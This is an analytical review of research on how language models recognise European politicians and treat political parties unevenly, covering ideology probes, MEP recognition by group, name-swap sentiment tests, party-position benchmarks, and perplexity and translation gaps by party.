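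The researchers sampled statements from each round of questioning and had another model check them against search results. About 75% were true, and the figure for statements about people was almost the same (74.2%). Politics had the highest error rate of the seven domains, at 27.3%, but the sample may have been tiny, since 3 false statements out of 11 would give that figure. In most of the errors they examined by hand, the model gave a related but wrong answer about a real subject. For example, GPT-4.1 put William McKinley in the wrong Ohio congressional district. A similar error for an MEP would be naming a plausible but wrong party from the right country.

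Accuracy did not fall in later rounds, even though fewer of the subjects had an entry in Wikidata. This does not necessarily contradict the research on frequency, because the subjects came from GPT-4.1's own answers, so MEPs missing from those answers could not lower the score.

The same problem limits the audit's comparison of parties, which cannot show whether GPT-4.1 leaves out more politicians from some parties than from others. The database has 11,781 statements of membership for US Democrats and 9,452 for Republicans. It has about as many favourable facts, such as awards, per Democrat (0.359) as per Republican (0.361), and the figures for the German left and right are also close, at 0.348 and 0.330. This is good evidence against a strong slant in the facts GPT-4.1 gives about the politicians it names.

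In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) had three models write encyclopedia articles from memory, following the links in each article to the next subject. They checked a random sample of GPT-5-mini's articles on subjects that Wikipedia covers. Wikipedia confirmed 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither confirmed nor contradicted 30.5%. The share of claims confirmed fell from 94% one link away from the starting subject to 56% six links away, while the share contradicted never exceeded 2%.

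Saeed and Razniewski attribute the unsettled claims more to limited evidence than to invention. That is too generous for obscure people, because sources rarely contradict an invented detail about someone they hardly cover. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three models' collections, so a politician whom one model brings up may be missing from another. The software also merged people with identical names, so a lesser-known politician could end up without an entry separate from a famous namesake's.

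### Lawmakers' positions inside the model

A model may also store roughly where a politician stands, and researchers can look for this without relying on the model's answers. Kim, Evans and Schein (2025), in *Linear Representations of Political Perspective Emerge in Large Language Models*, did so for the US president and everyone who served in the 2019 to 2021 Congress, 552 politicians in total. Political scientists use recorded votes to give each of them a DW-NOMINATE score from −1 (most liberal) to +1 (most conservative).

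Kim and colleagues asked three models, each with about 7 billion parameters, for a statement by each politician, giving the name but no party. They recorded the activations (the internal numbers a model computes as it reads) of each attention head, a component that carries information from earlier words to later ones. For each head, they fitted a linear probe, a weighted sum of the activations with weights chosen to predict the politicians' scores. They fitted it on half the politicians and tested it on the other half.

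Using the best head in each model, the probes' ranking of the unseen politicians correlated with their real order at 0.85 to 0.86. Averaging the best 32 heads raised this to between 0.86 and 0.89. When the researchers shuffled the scores among the politicians, the correlation fell to about 0.15. The same probes also ranked 400 news outlets by political slant, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.80, so they had captured something more general than memorised scores.

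In a two-party system, most of this accuracy could come from knowing who is a Democrat and who is a Republican. If two parties were of equal size and their scores did not overlap, which is close to the situation in Congress, a probe that detected only party and ordered the members of each party at random would reach a correlation of 0.75. The higher figures suggest that the models also store some differences within each party. Kim and colleagues warn that the method may work less well in less polarised systems.

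Nourji (2026), in *Political Ideology in Large Language Models*, repeated the experiment with 695 MEPs from the 1999 to 2004 Parliament. The best correlations were 0.42 for Llama 2, 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.67 for Llama 3.1. All three are lower than the 0.75 that a probe would reach by detecting only whether an MEP belonged to the left or right half of the chamber. The same models reached 0.80 to 0.87 for US Congresses of those years, so the age of the material does not explain the weak results.

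Nourji suggests that MEPs appear less often in English training text than members of Congress do, which would fit the evidence on frequency. But other explanations are possible, since much of the writing about MEPs is in other languages and the European left–right scale may not match the American one. Nourji did not count mentions, so the experiment cannot separate these explanations. It also covers only models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may know much more about MEPs.

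## Which politicians a model recognises, and what their names change

Only one published test appears to break down the politicians a model recognises by European Parliament group. It began as a side check in which Kreutner and colleagues tested which facts about an MEP help a model predict the MEP's votes. They repeated part of their simulation with shorter persona prompts, including one that gave only the MEP's name, then looked for the MEP's political group in the reasoning the model wrote before each vote.

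### The name-only test

The model was Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the smaller of the study's two Llama models. For each proposal, it received a member's name and speeches from the debate in which placeholders replaced the names of politicians, parties and groups. It explained its reasoning and then voted. The researchers ran every case three times. With 47 proposals, a member who took part in every vote has 141 answers, and the average member has about 117. A member counted as known if any of these answers mentioned the member's group.

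The model passed this test for 150 of 653 members, or 23%. The member counts in the table are estimates based on each group's seats in May 2024.

| Group | Recognition rate | Members recognised (estimate) | Main phrases that counted as a mention |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 23.7% | 9 | "GUE/NGL", "the Left", "Left group" |
| S&D | 20.7% | 29 | "S&D", "SD", "Socialists and Democrats" |
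| Greens/EFA | 54.9% | 40 | "Greens", "Green Party", "European Free Alliance" |
| Renew | 16.0% | 16 | "Renew Europe", "Renew Group", "ALDE" |
| EPP | 25.6% | 45 | "EPP", "People's Party", "Christian Democrat" |
| ECR | 9.0% | 6 | "ECR", "Reformist" |
| ID | 8.6% | 5 | "ID", "Identity and Democracy" |

Kreutner and colleagues describe this distribution as "biased towards center parties", which is true only if the Greens are a centre party. S&D, Renew and the Greens, which the paper elsewhere calls centrist, have a combined rate of 27%, compared with 19% for the other four groups. Without the Greens, the combined rate for S&D and Renew is also 19%.

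If the centre is defined as S&D, Renew and the EPP, the claim that the model recognises centrist politicians more often is wrong. The model recognised about 90 of the 419 members of these groups (21%) and about 60 of the 236 members of the other groups (25%). It also recognised a smaller share of members from Renew, the liberal group that sits in the middle of the chamber, than from The Left.

Some of these differences could be due to chance. The Left had so few members that its nine recognised ones are compatible with an underlying rate of about 13% to 39%, so its lead over Renew means little. But the Greens' lead over every other group is too large to be due to chance, and so is the gap between the two right-wing groups together (9%) and both S&D and the EPP. Group size doesn't explain the Greens' lead, since the model recognised about six times as many Greens as members of the similarly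 sized ECR. Nationality might explain some of it, because the Greens' largest delegation came from Germany and the ECR's from Poland.

The result therefore looks more like a disadvantage for the right than an advantage for the centre, though even this interpretation depends on how well the count measures knowledge.

### Problems with counting group names

The scoring was more lenient for some groups than for others. For a Green MEP, "the Green Party" counted as naming the European group. "People's Party" counted for a member of the EPP, even if the answer referred to the Austrian or Spanish party of that name. But "Social Democratic Party" or "Labour Party" did not count for a member of S&D, "liberal" did not count for Renew, and "conservative" did not count for the ECR. The three groups with the highest rates (the Greens, the EPP and The Left) are also the ones whose accepted phrases include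 everyday names for national parties.

A separate search for the national party probably missed many mentions too, because it used the exact wording on the European Parliament's website, where many party names are not in English.

The choice of proposals may also have raised the recognition rate for Greens. The Parliament's environment committee was responsible for 16 of the 47, although two of those concerned medicines and health data. A model that knows nothing about a politician might still write "As a member of the Greens" in a debate on restoring nature. The researchers searched each member's answers only for that member's own group, so this guess would count as recognition if the politician were a Green and go unnoticed if the politician belonged to the EPP.

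With so many answers per member, even rare mistakes matter. Suppose the invented parliament of Harbour and Hill has a third party, Meadow, which campaigns on the environment. The model wrongly assigns politicians to Meadow in one answer out of 250, whoever they are. The chance that this happens at least once in 117 answers is

1 − (249/250)¹¹⁷ ≈ 0.37

The model would therefore appear to recognise 37% of the Meadow members it has never heard of. A researcher can correct for this by checking how often the answers for other parties' members mention Meadow. Call this false-mention rate f, the measured recognition rate r, and the share of members the model really knows k. If known members always get a mention and unknown ones get it with probability f, then

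r = k + (1 − k) × f, so k = (r − f) / (1 − f)

| Party | Measured rate (r) | False-mention rate (f) | Corrected rate (k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meadow | 55% | 37% | 29% |
| Hill | 10% | 2% | 8% |

The correction roughly halves Meadow's lead over Hill. It assumes that the model is equally likely to make the mistake for members of every party, which may not be true if, for example, the model tends to associate German names with Meadow. Nobody has reported the false-mention rate for the Greens in the real test, but anyone with the model's original answers could calculate it by searching every answer for all seven groups.

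### What silence shows

The count can also miss politicians the model knows. The model mentioned the member's group in only 49% of its answers when the prompt included it, and in 31% when the prompt included all the facts. A single answer that omits the group is therefore poor evidence that the model doesn't know the politician.

A hundred such answers probably aren't good evidence, because the model seems less likely to mention a fact it remembers than one supplied in the prompt. It mentioned the right country in 61% of its answers when the prompt gave the country, but in 3.3% when the prompt gave only a name, even though many names make the country easy to guess.

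Adding the country to the prompt also reduced correct mentions of the group from 0.73% of answers to 0.15%. Changing the prompt can't have removed information about a politician's group from the model, so the measure partly reflects what the model happens to write about.

Still, the results probably reflect some real knowledge. About 600 of the roughly 83,000 name-only answers (0.73%) mentioned the right group, though a few of these may be for members without a group. If the mentions had fallen at random among the members of each group, about 180 would have been enough to produce the rates in the table. The other 400 or so must have gone to members who already had a correct mention, as one would expect if the model knew some politicians and not others.

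Guesses based on names could produce a similar pattern. *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) examined how alike politicians appear in the outputs of language models. Politicians did not separate consistently by ideology, but Japanese, Ukrainian and Russian politicians formed small clusters, each containing several political alignments. Shared first names also made politicians look alike, sometimes more than a shared party did. Names and nationality had the most visible effect for people who are less distinctive or less often mentioned, as most MEPs are.

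### Asking the model directly

A simpler check would be to ask the model which group a politician belonged to in early 2024 and record both right and wrong answers. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026), a study of posts by the leaders of Spain's three main parties, includes a direct check of this kind, with 20 requests about each leader. The requests use five wordings for each of four subjects: whether the model recognises the name, the leader's party and role, their place on a left–right scale, and their positions on issues. The same check would work for backbenchers, who are a harder test than party leaders.

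Nobody appears to have published such a test for all MEPs, or repeated the name-only test with a newer or larger model. The strongest current models would almost certainly recognise more than 23% of members, since they have stored most of the rare Wikipedia facts that researchers have tested them on. It is unknown whether the gap between the Greens and the right would shrink, but it could be largely a result of using one small model and one list of phrases.

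Recent work suggests that language models can place many members of the Swiss parliament accurately, at least when supplemented with graph data (information about how things are connected). In *Graph-Augmented LLMs for Swiss MP Ideology Prediction* (2026), the best model-based scores for 225 members had a correlation of 0.963 with scores based on their votes. The scores were most consistent for the three smaller centre blocs and more scattered for the blocs around the right-wing Swiss People's Party and the Social Democrats. The model also placed Social Democrats further to the right than their votes did. It placed centre politicians more consistently, but the graph data makes it unclear how much of this advantage comes from the model's memory of them.

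### The same sentence with different names

Recognising a politician can also change how a model classifies the sentiment of a text. Elbouanani, Dufraisse and Popescu (2025), in *Analyzing Political Bias in LLMs via Target-Oriented Sentiment Classification*, measured this by swapping the names in sentences and having models decide whether each sentence expressed a positive, neutral or negative view of the person named. The right answer for a sentence such as "X has limited means but contributed to solving this conflict" should be the same whoever X is.

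The researchers took 450 sentences from European news reports, 150 for each of the three answers. They kept only sentences that would still make sense with another politician's name, and wrote a male and a female version of each. They then inserted the names of 1,319 politicians and gave the sentences to seven models in English, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Chinese. The models produced nearly 25 million answers.

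The researchers chose politicians from Wikidata who were mentioned most in a large collection of news articles, while balancing countries and political alignments. These politicians are therefore much better known than the average MEP. The researchers used eight alignments: far left, left, centre left, centre, centre right, right, far right and "big tent", for parties that span several positions. If Wikidata gave a party several labels, they averaged them and rounded away from the centre, so their "left" includes some parties that others would call centre-left.

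To measure how much the name matters, they used entropy, a standard measure of how mixed a set of answers is. For one sentence, let p be the share of names that receive a given label. The entropy is

H = −Σ p log₂ p

where the sum runs over the three labels. If all 1,319 names receive "positive", H is 0. If half receive "positive" and half "neutral", H is 1, and an even three-way split gives the maximum of about 1.58. The inconsistency score is the average of H over the 450 sentences. An ideal classifier would score 0, but all 42 combinations of model and language scored above it.

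Inconsistency shows that names matter but not which politicians they help, so the researchers also compared average sentiment by political alignment. Across models and languages, average sentiment was highest for politicians on the left, centre left and centre, and lowest for those on the right and far right. The differences were larger in English, French and Spanish than in the other three languages.

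On a scale from −1 to +1, the lowest individual scores belonged to Adolf Hitler (−0.81) and Heinrich Himmler (−0.55). Marine Le Pen scored −0.28 and Donald Trump −0.23. The highest scores belonged to the anti-Mafia judge Giovanni Falcone (+0.14), John F. Kennedy (+0.13) and Jacinda Ardern, a former prime minister of New Zealand (+0.12). Disliked names therefore lowered scores far more than admired names raised them. A few notorious names don't explain the overall pattern, though, because it also appears in statistical tests that use only the rank order of the scores.

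### Left, centre or both?

The models differed in how they treated the far left. In English, French and Spanish, the larger Llama model (70 billion parameters) rated far-left politicians below those of the left, centre left and centre, and about level with the centre right. This fits a preference for a broad middle that extends further to the left than to the right. GPT-4o mini followed a different pattern in French and Spanish, where it rated the left above both the centre left and the centre, and did not clearly distinguish the far left from the left. (Its English results are hard to use, because the paper gives identical test figures for English and Chinese, presumably through a copying error.)

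Both models rated the centre-right lower than the centre. Among the party families that count as the centre here, Christian democrats and mainstream conservatives did worse than liberals and social democrats, so centre politicians' names do not all carry the same advantage.

Larger models showed stronger and more consistent effects. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 showed no significant bias against the far right in Arabic, but the 70-billion-parameter version did. The larger version of Qwen, a Chinese model, also gave more similar answers across languages than the smaller one. Elbouanani and colleagues suggest that larger models can pick up more of the implicit patterns in their training data. Larger models may also recognise more of the names, which would strengthen the effects because a politician's reputation can affect an answer only if the model knows something about the politician.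 If so, knowing more about politicians would not make models more even-handed.

The models seem to connect the names with real political relationships. On a scale where 1 means that the full patterns of answers for two politicians are identical, the similarity in English was 0.92 for Pedro Sánchez and Olaf Scholz, both social democrats, and 0.89 for the left-wingers Jean-Luc Mélenchon and Jeremy Corbyn. These four politicians are famous, so the results are consistent with the finding that first names and nationality matter more than ideology, which applied most strongly to obscure politicians.

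The prompt may have exaggerated the bias against the far right. Every question came with nine solved examples for the model to follow. One of the three negative examples was about Marine Le Pen, and no far-right politician appeared in a positive or neutral one. Angela Merkel, by contrast, appeared in one positive and two negative examples. The researchers found similar patterns when they changed the format of the answers, but this change would not remove the effect of the examples. Rerunning the test with invented people in the examples would show whether the original examples exaggerated the bias.

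The task was also difficult. With the original names, four of the models achieved F1 scores between 0.53 and 0.74, depending on the language. Many of the sentences express their view indirectly, and a name may affect the answer most when the wording is ambiguous. If so, the bias would be smaller for plainly worded praise or criticism.

### Replacing the names

The researchers next replaced each politician's name with a fictional one, which GPT-4 invented to match the politician's gender, country and year of birth. When the models classified the sentences again, most of the differences between alignments disappeared, and accuracy rose slightly in most cases. The change halved the bias, according to *Analyzing and reducing political bias in large language models*, a summary by CEA-List, the French institute where the three researchers work.

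This is good evidence that the ratings depended on what the models had learned about the politicians, not just on the sound of their names. It is weaker evidence that party or ideology affected the ratings, because a fictional person also lacks a record in office, scandals and fame. Another test could assign a party to each fictional name. If the ratings then differed by party, personal reputation could not be the cause.

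Some differences remained with the fictional names. Women's names averaged +0.03 and men's −0.01, which matters because about 90% of the far-right politicians were men, compared with 75% of the whole sample. Russian and other non-Western names also tended to score lower. Among the invented people, Vladimir Antonov scored −0.057 and Talita Ribeiro +0.036. These effects are small compared with the −0.28 for Le Pen, but they appear even though the models have no information about the people named.

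Replacing names is a practical fix for someone who uses a model to measure the tone of news coverage, since the software can restore the real names afterwards. It can't help a voter who asks a chatbot about a particular politician, because the answer depends on the name.

### Knowing what parties stand for

A model that recognises few of a party's politicians may still know the party's policies. Germany is a good place to test this because its parties' answers to a set of policy statements are public. Before each major election, the Federal Agency for Civic Education asks the parties to agree, disagree or stay neutral on usually 38 statements. Voters can compare their own answers with the parties' in an online tool, the Wahl-O-Mat.

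*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) used these answers to test 39 models for the German public sector. Each model received a statement, a party's name and the year, and had to predict the party's answer. The test covers 4,788 answers from 64 parties in the federal elections of 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025.

The best two models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o mini, got 67.1% right. Answering "agree" every time would have scored 47.5%. Larger models generally did better, though GPT-4o mini is one of the smaller ones. European models had no advantage, and *MÖVE* (2026), the researchers' longer report, gives a median of 31.2% for small European models, which is worse than picking one of the three answers at random. None of the ten best models in the test is among the strongest available in late 2026, so 67.1% is a poor guide to what current chatbots know.

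GPT-4o mini also could not have memorised the parties' answers for the 2025 election, because its training data end in 2023. It had to infer them from each party's earlier positions or general outlook, which is easier for a party with a consistent ideology than for one that has changed course.

Dalerci and colleagues do not report accuracy by party or party size, and readers can learn very little from the overall score about accuracy for the parties most people vote for. The six main parties, with the CDU and CSU counted as one, account for only about a fifth of the 4,788 answers. A model with a large bias in favour of established parties, which got 95% right for those six and 60% for all the others, would score 67% overall, the same as a model with no such bias that got 67% right for every party.

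An earlier German test does compare the main parties. *GermanPartiesQA* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) used 418 Wahl-O-Mat statements from ten state elections and one federal election to test six commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet, on the positions of the parties in the 2021 to 2025 Bundestag. The models had a limited ability to state the parties' positions correctly, and their accuracy was particularly low for centrist parties, which goes against the idea of an advantage for the centre.

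One possible reason is that parties near the ends of the spectrum have positions that are easier to predict. A model that has learned only that the AfD is a far-right party can predict its answer to a statement about taking in more asylum seekers. The CDU's centre-right label is less useful for predicting its answer when the party has compromised with a coalition partner on the issue or its state branches disagree. Models may also be better at comparing parties than at locating them. According to *Knowing Which, Not How Much* (2026), they can put parties' positions in order even when they cannot place each one on the spectrum.

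To separate knowledge from guessing, a test would need to report a model's accuracy for each party on the statements where the party's answer differs from what its ideology suggests. A model can't do well on those statements simply by knowing whether a party is on the left or right.

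## Which parties' language models predict best

A model can describe a party's positions accurately and still be poor at predicting how its politicians write and speak. This matters because a model seldom produces wording to which it gives a low probability, whether translating or drafting a speech. Lerner and Yvon (2026) compared parties using ten models and three collections of political text, covering 37 languages. The models predicted the language of social democrats best and that of nationalists worst, but being in the centre gave liberals little advantage.

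### Perplexity and bits per character

Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, define it for a text W of N words as

perplexity(W) = P(w₁ w₂ … w_N)^(−1/N)

P is the probability that the model gives to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities it gives to each word after reading the words before it. Suppose a model reads "We support the budget" and gives the four words these probabilities:

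| Word | Probability | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| We | 1/4 | 2 |
| support | 1/8 | 3 |
| the | 1/2 | 1 |
| budget | 1/4 | 2 |

The product is 1/256, or 8 bits, and the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely words. If the sentence were "We reject the budget" and the model gave "reject" a probability of 1/32, the total would be 10 bits and the perplexity about 5.7. A party that votes against most budgets could therefore be harder to predict even if its speeches were otherwise identical to other parties'.

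Real models predict tokens, and the software that cuts text into tokens (the tokeniser) affects the score. If it cut "budget" into "bud" and "get", the sentence could still cost 8 bits, but the model would spread them over five tokens and the perplexity would drop to 3.0. The prediction would be no better. Jurafsky and Martin warn that the perplexities of two models are comparable only if their vocabularies are identical. Dividing by characters avoids the problem:

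bits per character = −log₂ P(W) / number of characters in W

"We support the budget" has 21 characters with spaces, so it costs 8/21, or about 0.38 bits per character, however the tokeniser cuts it.

Long texts also tend to get better average scores, because a model has little context when it predicts the first words of a text and more later. For election programmes and national parliaments, Lerner and Yvon sorted the texts in each language into 100 length bands and sampled them so that every party had the same mix of lengths. If an invented party, Harbour, had 300 short texts and 800 long ones, and another, Hill, had 100 short and 200 long, this method would keep all of Hill's texts and take 300 short and 600 long ones from Harbour, giving each party two long texts for every short one.

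### Election programmes and national parliaments

The election programmes come from the Manifesto Corpus, a collection that political scientists use to compare parties. Lerner and Yvon used its five largest party families and the ten languages in which all five appear, including Danish and Hebrew. In each language, they ranked the families by bits per character, giving 0 points to the worst-predicted family and 4 to the best. A family's score is its average over the ten languages, so each family would score 2.0 if none were favoured overall.

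| Party family | Score (range across models) |
|---|---|
| Social democrats | 3.0 to 3.3 |
| Conservatives | 2.4 to 3.1 |
| Left | 1.5 to 2.2 |
| Liberals | 1.5 to 2.0 |
| Nationalists | 0.4 to 0.8 |

With only ten languages, chance could shift these scores substantially. If every order of the five families were equally likely in each language, a family's score would have a standard deviation of about 0.45. The nationalists' score is roughly three standard deviations below 2.0 and the social democrats' is more than two above it, differences that are hard to explain by chance. The scores for liberals and the left are consistent with even treatment.

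The ten models are also not fully independent, since they are the base and tuned versions of five models from three developers: Google's Gemma 3, two sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1. The largest has 70 billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about the much larger models behind current chatbots.

The two party families with an advantage are the ones that most often lead governments. A centrist position does not explain the advantage, because the models did not predict liberals better than the left.

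Portugal has the largest sample of national parliamentary speeches, with 16,677 texts from ten parties. The models predicted its Socialist Party, a centre-left party that has often governed, better than the radical-left Left Bloc and the far-right Chega. This fits the results for election programmes, but we would also expect it if models favoured the centre.

### Speeches in the European Parliament

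The third collection, 21-EuroParl, is a better test because it separates more groups. It contains sentences from European Parliament debates between 2009 and 2011, each in 21 languages, with the speaker's political group. The liberal group was then called ALDE, and Europe of Freedom and Democracy (EFD) was a small Eurosceptic group on the right, dominated by the UK Independence Party and Italy's Northern League. These are the results for the larger Llama model:

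| Group | Perplexity, base model | Perplexity, tuned model | Bits per character, base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 19.7 | 22.7 | 0.98 |
| S&D | 17.7 | 20.4 | 0.94 |
| Greens/EFA | 21.0 | 24.4 | 1.01 |
| ALDE | 20.6 | 23.8 | 1.00 |
| EPP | 17.8 | 20.4 | 0.95 |
| ECR | 21.6 | 24.9 | 1.01 |
| EFD | 17.9 | 20.5 | 0.95 |
| Non-attached members | 21.7 | 25.2 | 1.02 |

Over an average sentence of about 160 characters, the gap between 0.94 and 1.02 bits per character adds up to about 13 bits, which makes the sentence about 7,000 times less probable.

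All ten models predict speeches by the two largest groups, the EPP and S&D, best. Both are centre groups, but so are the liberals, whose speeches the models predict far worse, and about as badly as the Left's. Three of the five base models predict the Left's speeches better than the liberals'. With one large exception, the results fit an advantage for the two largest groups better than a pull towards the centre.

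EFD is an exception, because its speeches are almost as predictable as those of the EPP and S&D in every model, although it was one of the smallest groups and hostile to the European Parliament. Having many speeches originally in English doesn't explain this, since the ECR, whose largest delegation was the British Conservatives, is among the least predictable groups. Speeches by Nigel Farage, EFD's best-known speaker, circulated widely online. Models predict a speech unusually well when it appears many times in their training data, which may explain EFD's result, but nobody has tested this.

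A few frequent speakers could also account for the result. In *Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition*, Herron, Richard and colleagues (2026) recommend averaging over each speaker's sentences before averaging over the group, because otherwise the group's score depends mostly on whoever talks most. The order of averaging matters a lot for a group of about 30 members. Sentence length is another possible cause, because Lerner and Yvon used all 23,386 test sentences here rather than a length-matched sample.

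A model's knowledge of a group's members appears to have little to do with how well it predicts their speeches. In the name-only test by Kreutner and colleagues, the smaller Llama 3.1 model recognised a larger share of Greens than of any other group. Yet the Greens' speeches are among the hardest for the same model to predict, with a base perplexity of 30.1 compared with 25.1 for the EPP. The contrast is large, although the two tests cover different parliaments.

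### Before and after instruction tuning

Unlike questionnaires, perplexity works on base models, so Lerner and Yvon could compare each base model with its tuned version on the same sentences. Across the eight groups, the correlation between base and tuned perplexities was 0.99 for the Qwen and Llama models and 0.97 for Gemma.

A correlation near 1 means that the groups keep their relative positions, but it does not show whether the gaps between them have changed. None of the five models predicts the groups more evenly after tuning. For the two Llama models, the gap between the best- and worst-predicted groups is 0.08 bits per character both before and after tuning. For Gemma, it grows from 0.07 to 0.11. Tuning made Gemma far worse at predicting parliamentary speech in general (its perplexity for S&D rose from 36.5 to 157.3), and its predictions worsened most for the groups it already predicted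 badly.

Lerner and Yvon infer that the unfairness comes from pretraining. The evidence rules out instruction tuning as the main source of these gaps, though tuning could still change the positions a chatbot states. But the evidence doesn't show that the pretraining data neglected some parties. If the ECR's speeches were simply harder for any reader to predict, base and tuned models would both rank them low, as would models from different developers, so the agreement between models fits either explanation.

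Increasing model size does not narrow the gap in Llama, where the worst-predicted group's perplexity is about 23% higher than the best-predicted group's in both the 8-billion and the 70-billion-parameter base versions. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), the paper that introduced DeepMind's Gopher, reports the same pattern for dialects, with higher perplexity for tweets in African American English than for tweets in white-aligned English at every model size. Predictions for both dialects improved at about the same rate as models grew, so the gap remained.

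### Translating the same speeches

Whether a perplexity gap has consequences depends on what people use the model for, and translation is one use with obvious political implications. In *Assessing the Political Fairness of Multilingual LLMs*, Lerner and Yvon (2025) had the tuned versions of the five models translate the same 23,386 sentences between 21 languages, in all 420 directions. They scored the translations with two automatic measures. sBLEU counts the word sequences that a translation shares with the official one, and COMET is a separate model trained to estimate translation quality.

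In each direction, the worst-translated group received 0 points and the best 7, so even treatment would give an average of 3.5.

| Group | sBLEU score (range across models) | COMET score (range across models) |
|---|---|---|
| The Left (GUE/NGL) | 1.1 to 1.4 | 0.3 to 0.9 |
| S&D | 4.8 to 5.2 | 5.2 to 5.8 |
| Greens/EFA | 3.4 to 3.8 | 1.1 to 1.6 |
| ALDE | 4.7 to 5.1 | 4.5 to 5.3 |
| EPP | 4.4 to 5.2 | 5.8 to 6.7 |
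| ECR | 3.0 to 4.2 | 3.2 to 4.3 |
| EFD | 2.8 to 3.3 | 3.4 to 4.5 |
| Non-attached members | 1.5 to 2.2 | 0.8 to 2.4 |

The three centre groups' speeches are translated best. The liberals' speeches, which the models predict badly, are translated about as well as S&D's by sBLEU and a little less well by COMET. This is the clearest advantage for the centre in the evidence on political text, but these were also the three largest groups, so size could explain it equally well. The Greens are close to even treatment by one measure and near the bottom by the other.

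Ranking the parties exaggerates the differences between them. When the larger Llama model translates into English, S&D has the highest sBLEU score (41.6 out of 100) and the Left the lowest (39.8). Scores differ far more by source language, with 48.7 for translations from Spanish and 33.2 for those from Lithuanian. The order of the parties also changes when the same model translates into Finnish, where the Greens score highest and S&D and the EPP fall below the liberals and the ECR. A reader would probably not notice a difference of two points, and no human judges have confirmed that the automatic scores reflect a difference in translation quality.

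Lerner and Yvon checked whether the gaps arose because the groups spoke about different subjects, using the parliamentary committee attached to each debate as a rough guide to topic. Party still had a separate effect in at least 405 of the 420 directions by COMET, and in 255 to 331 by sBLEU. Accounting for the language in which the member originally spoke didn't remove the effect either. But debates under the same committee can be about very different things, so topic may still explain some of the remaining party effect.

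The 2026 study compares perplexity with translation quality. A model that assigns low probability to a group's text should be less likely to produce that text as a translation. For the base models, the correlation between a group's perplexity and its COMET score ranges from −0.43 to −0.88. With only eight groups, a correlation has to be about 0.74 in size before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, and only the two Qwen models exceed that. The correlation is stronger, from −0.64 to −0.95, when the model is given the original sentence and the researchers measure the perplexity of its official translation. This is unsurprising, because that measurement is very close to the translation task itself. Perplexity on its own is a fair guide to translation quality for some models, but it gives the wrong prediction for the liberals and EFD.

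The models may also have been trained on the debates used to test them. Parliament's debates are public, and developers of translation software have used them for two decades. Only 0.2% of the larger Qwen model's translations match the official version exactly, which Lerner and Yvon take as a sign of very little leakage. This is weak evidence, because training on a text can lower a model's perplexity on it even if the model doesn't reproduce it word for word.

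### Should perplexity be equal?

*Classist Tools* (2024) makes the usual case for equal perplexity. It found that models predict the speech of higher-class people in British and American shows better than that of lower-class people, and it treats such gaps as a disadvantage for the group with the higher perplexity. That is reasonable for people who have to rely on a model's output, but a gap can have causes other than what the model has failed to learn.

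Some text is simply less predictable. Jurafsky and Martin explain that every source of text has an entropy, the average number of bits that a perfect predictor would need, and that no model can do better than this on average. A model's score therefore has two parts:

model's bits per character = bits a perfect predictor needs + bits lost through the model's errors

Only the second part reflects how well the model has learned a party's language. Suppose Harbour's speakers rely on stock phrases and Hill's do not:

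| Party | Model's score | Perfect predictor | Lost through errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbour | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |
| Hill | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.07 |

The model has higher perplexity on Hill's language than on Harbour's, but it has learned Hill's language better. Equalising the two scores would require the model to become worse at predicting Harbour's language or to get closer to perfect prediction on Hill than on Harbour.

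Vérine, Pinot and Le Bronnec (2026), in *Equalized Generative Treatment*, propose a standard that avoids this. The distance between what the model generates and what a group really produces should be about the same for every group. One of the distances they consider, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the quantity in the "lost through errors" column. Nobody can calculate it for real speeches, because nobody knows what a perfect predictor would score. In their experiments on photographs and Wikipedia biographies of men and women, they instead use samples to estimate how much of the model's output resembles real examples (precision) and how much of the real variety the model covers (recall). A version for politics would compare speeches a model writes for each party with the party's own.

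*Liberals lecture, conservatives communicate*, a study of 381,609 speeches from several European countries, found that culturally liberal parties use more complex language than culturally conservative ones. If simple language is easier to predict, this could help to explain why EFD scores well and the Greens score poorly. It would also make the nationalists' low scores for election programmes more surprising, since their language should have given them an advantage. The study found no systematic link between complexity and economic position, so complexity doesn't obviously explain why the left does worse than social democrats.

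*Analysing Austrian Parliamentary Speeches by Predicting Party Affiliations* (2026) reports that coalition partners' language becomes more alike, while opposition parties' language diverges from it. A model that learns a coalition's shared language can use it to predict the language of every party in the coalition. The EPP and S&D may benefit similarly, because they often negotiated common positions and then defended them in the same terms. This would give established parties an advantage even if there were no shortage of text from the others.

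Names also complicate the comparison. *Who is better at math, Jenny or Jingzhen?* (2024) points out that frequent first names lower a text's perplexity, whatever the model associates with the people who have them. A speech that mentions Angela Merkel will be easier to predict than one that mentions a village mayor. The paper corrects for each group's average perplexity, which works for comparing descriptions within a group, but a comparison of parties is meant to measure that average. Replacing every name with a placeholder would be a better check here.

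Whether to remove such differences depends on the question. Herron and colleagues argue that in speech recognition, matching the difficulty of the texts isolates the effect of people's voices but misrepresents the service they receive if they really do speak differently. Similarly, an MEP who wants a good translation has reason to care about the full gap, whatever its cause, while a researcher testing whether pretraining neglected a party needs the gap that remains after matching topic, style and role in government.

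The training data could settle much of this, but the developers of these five models have not released it. Lerner and Yvon note that little is known about the data mixture behind Gemma or Qwen3, except that Qwen3's covers 119 languages. OLMo 2's corpus is public, so researchers could test directly whether the model is worse at predicting parties with less text in its training data. They could count how much text from each party the corpus contains and compare this with the model's perplexity on new speeches by the same parties.

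## Simulated votes in the European Parliament

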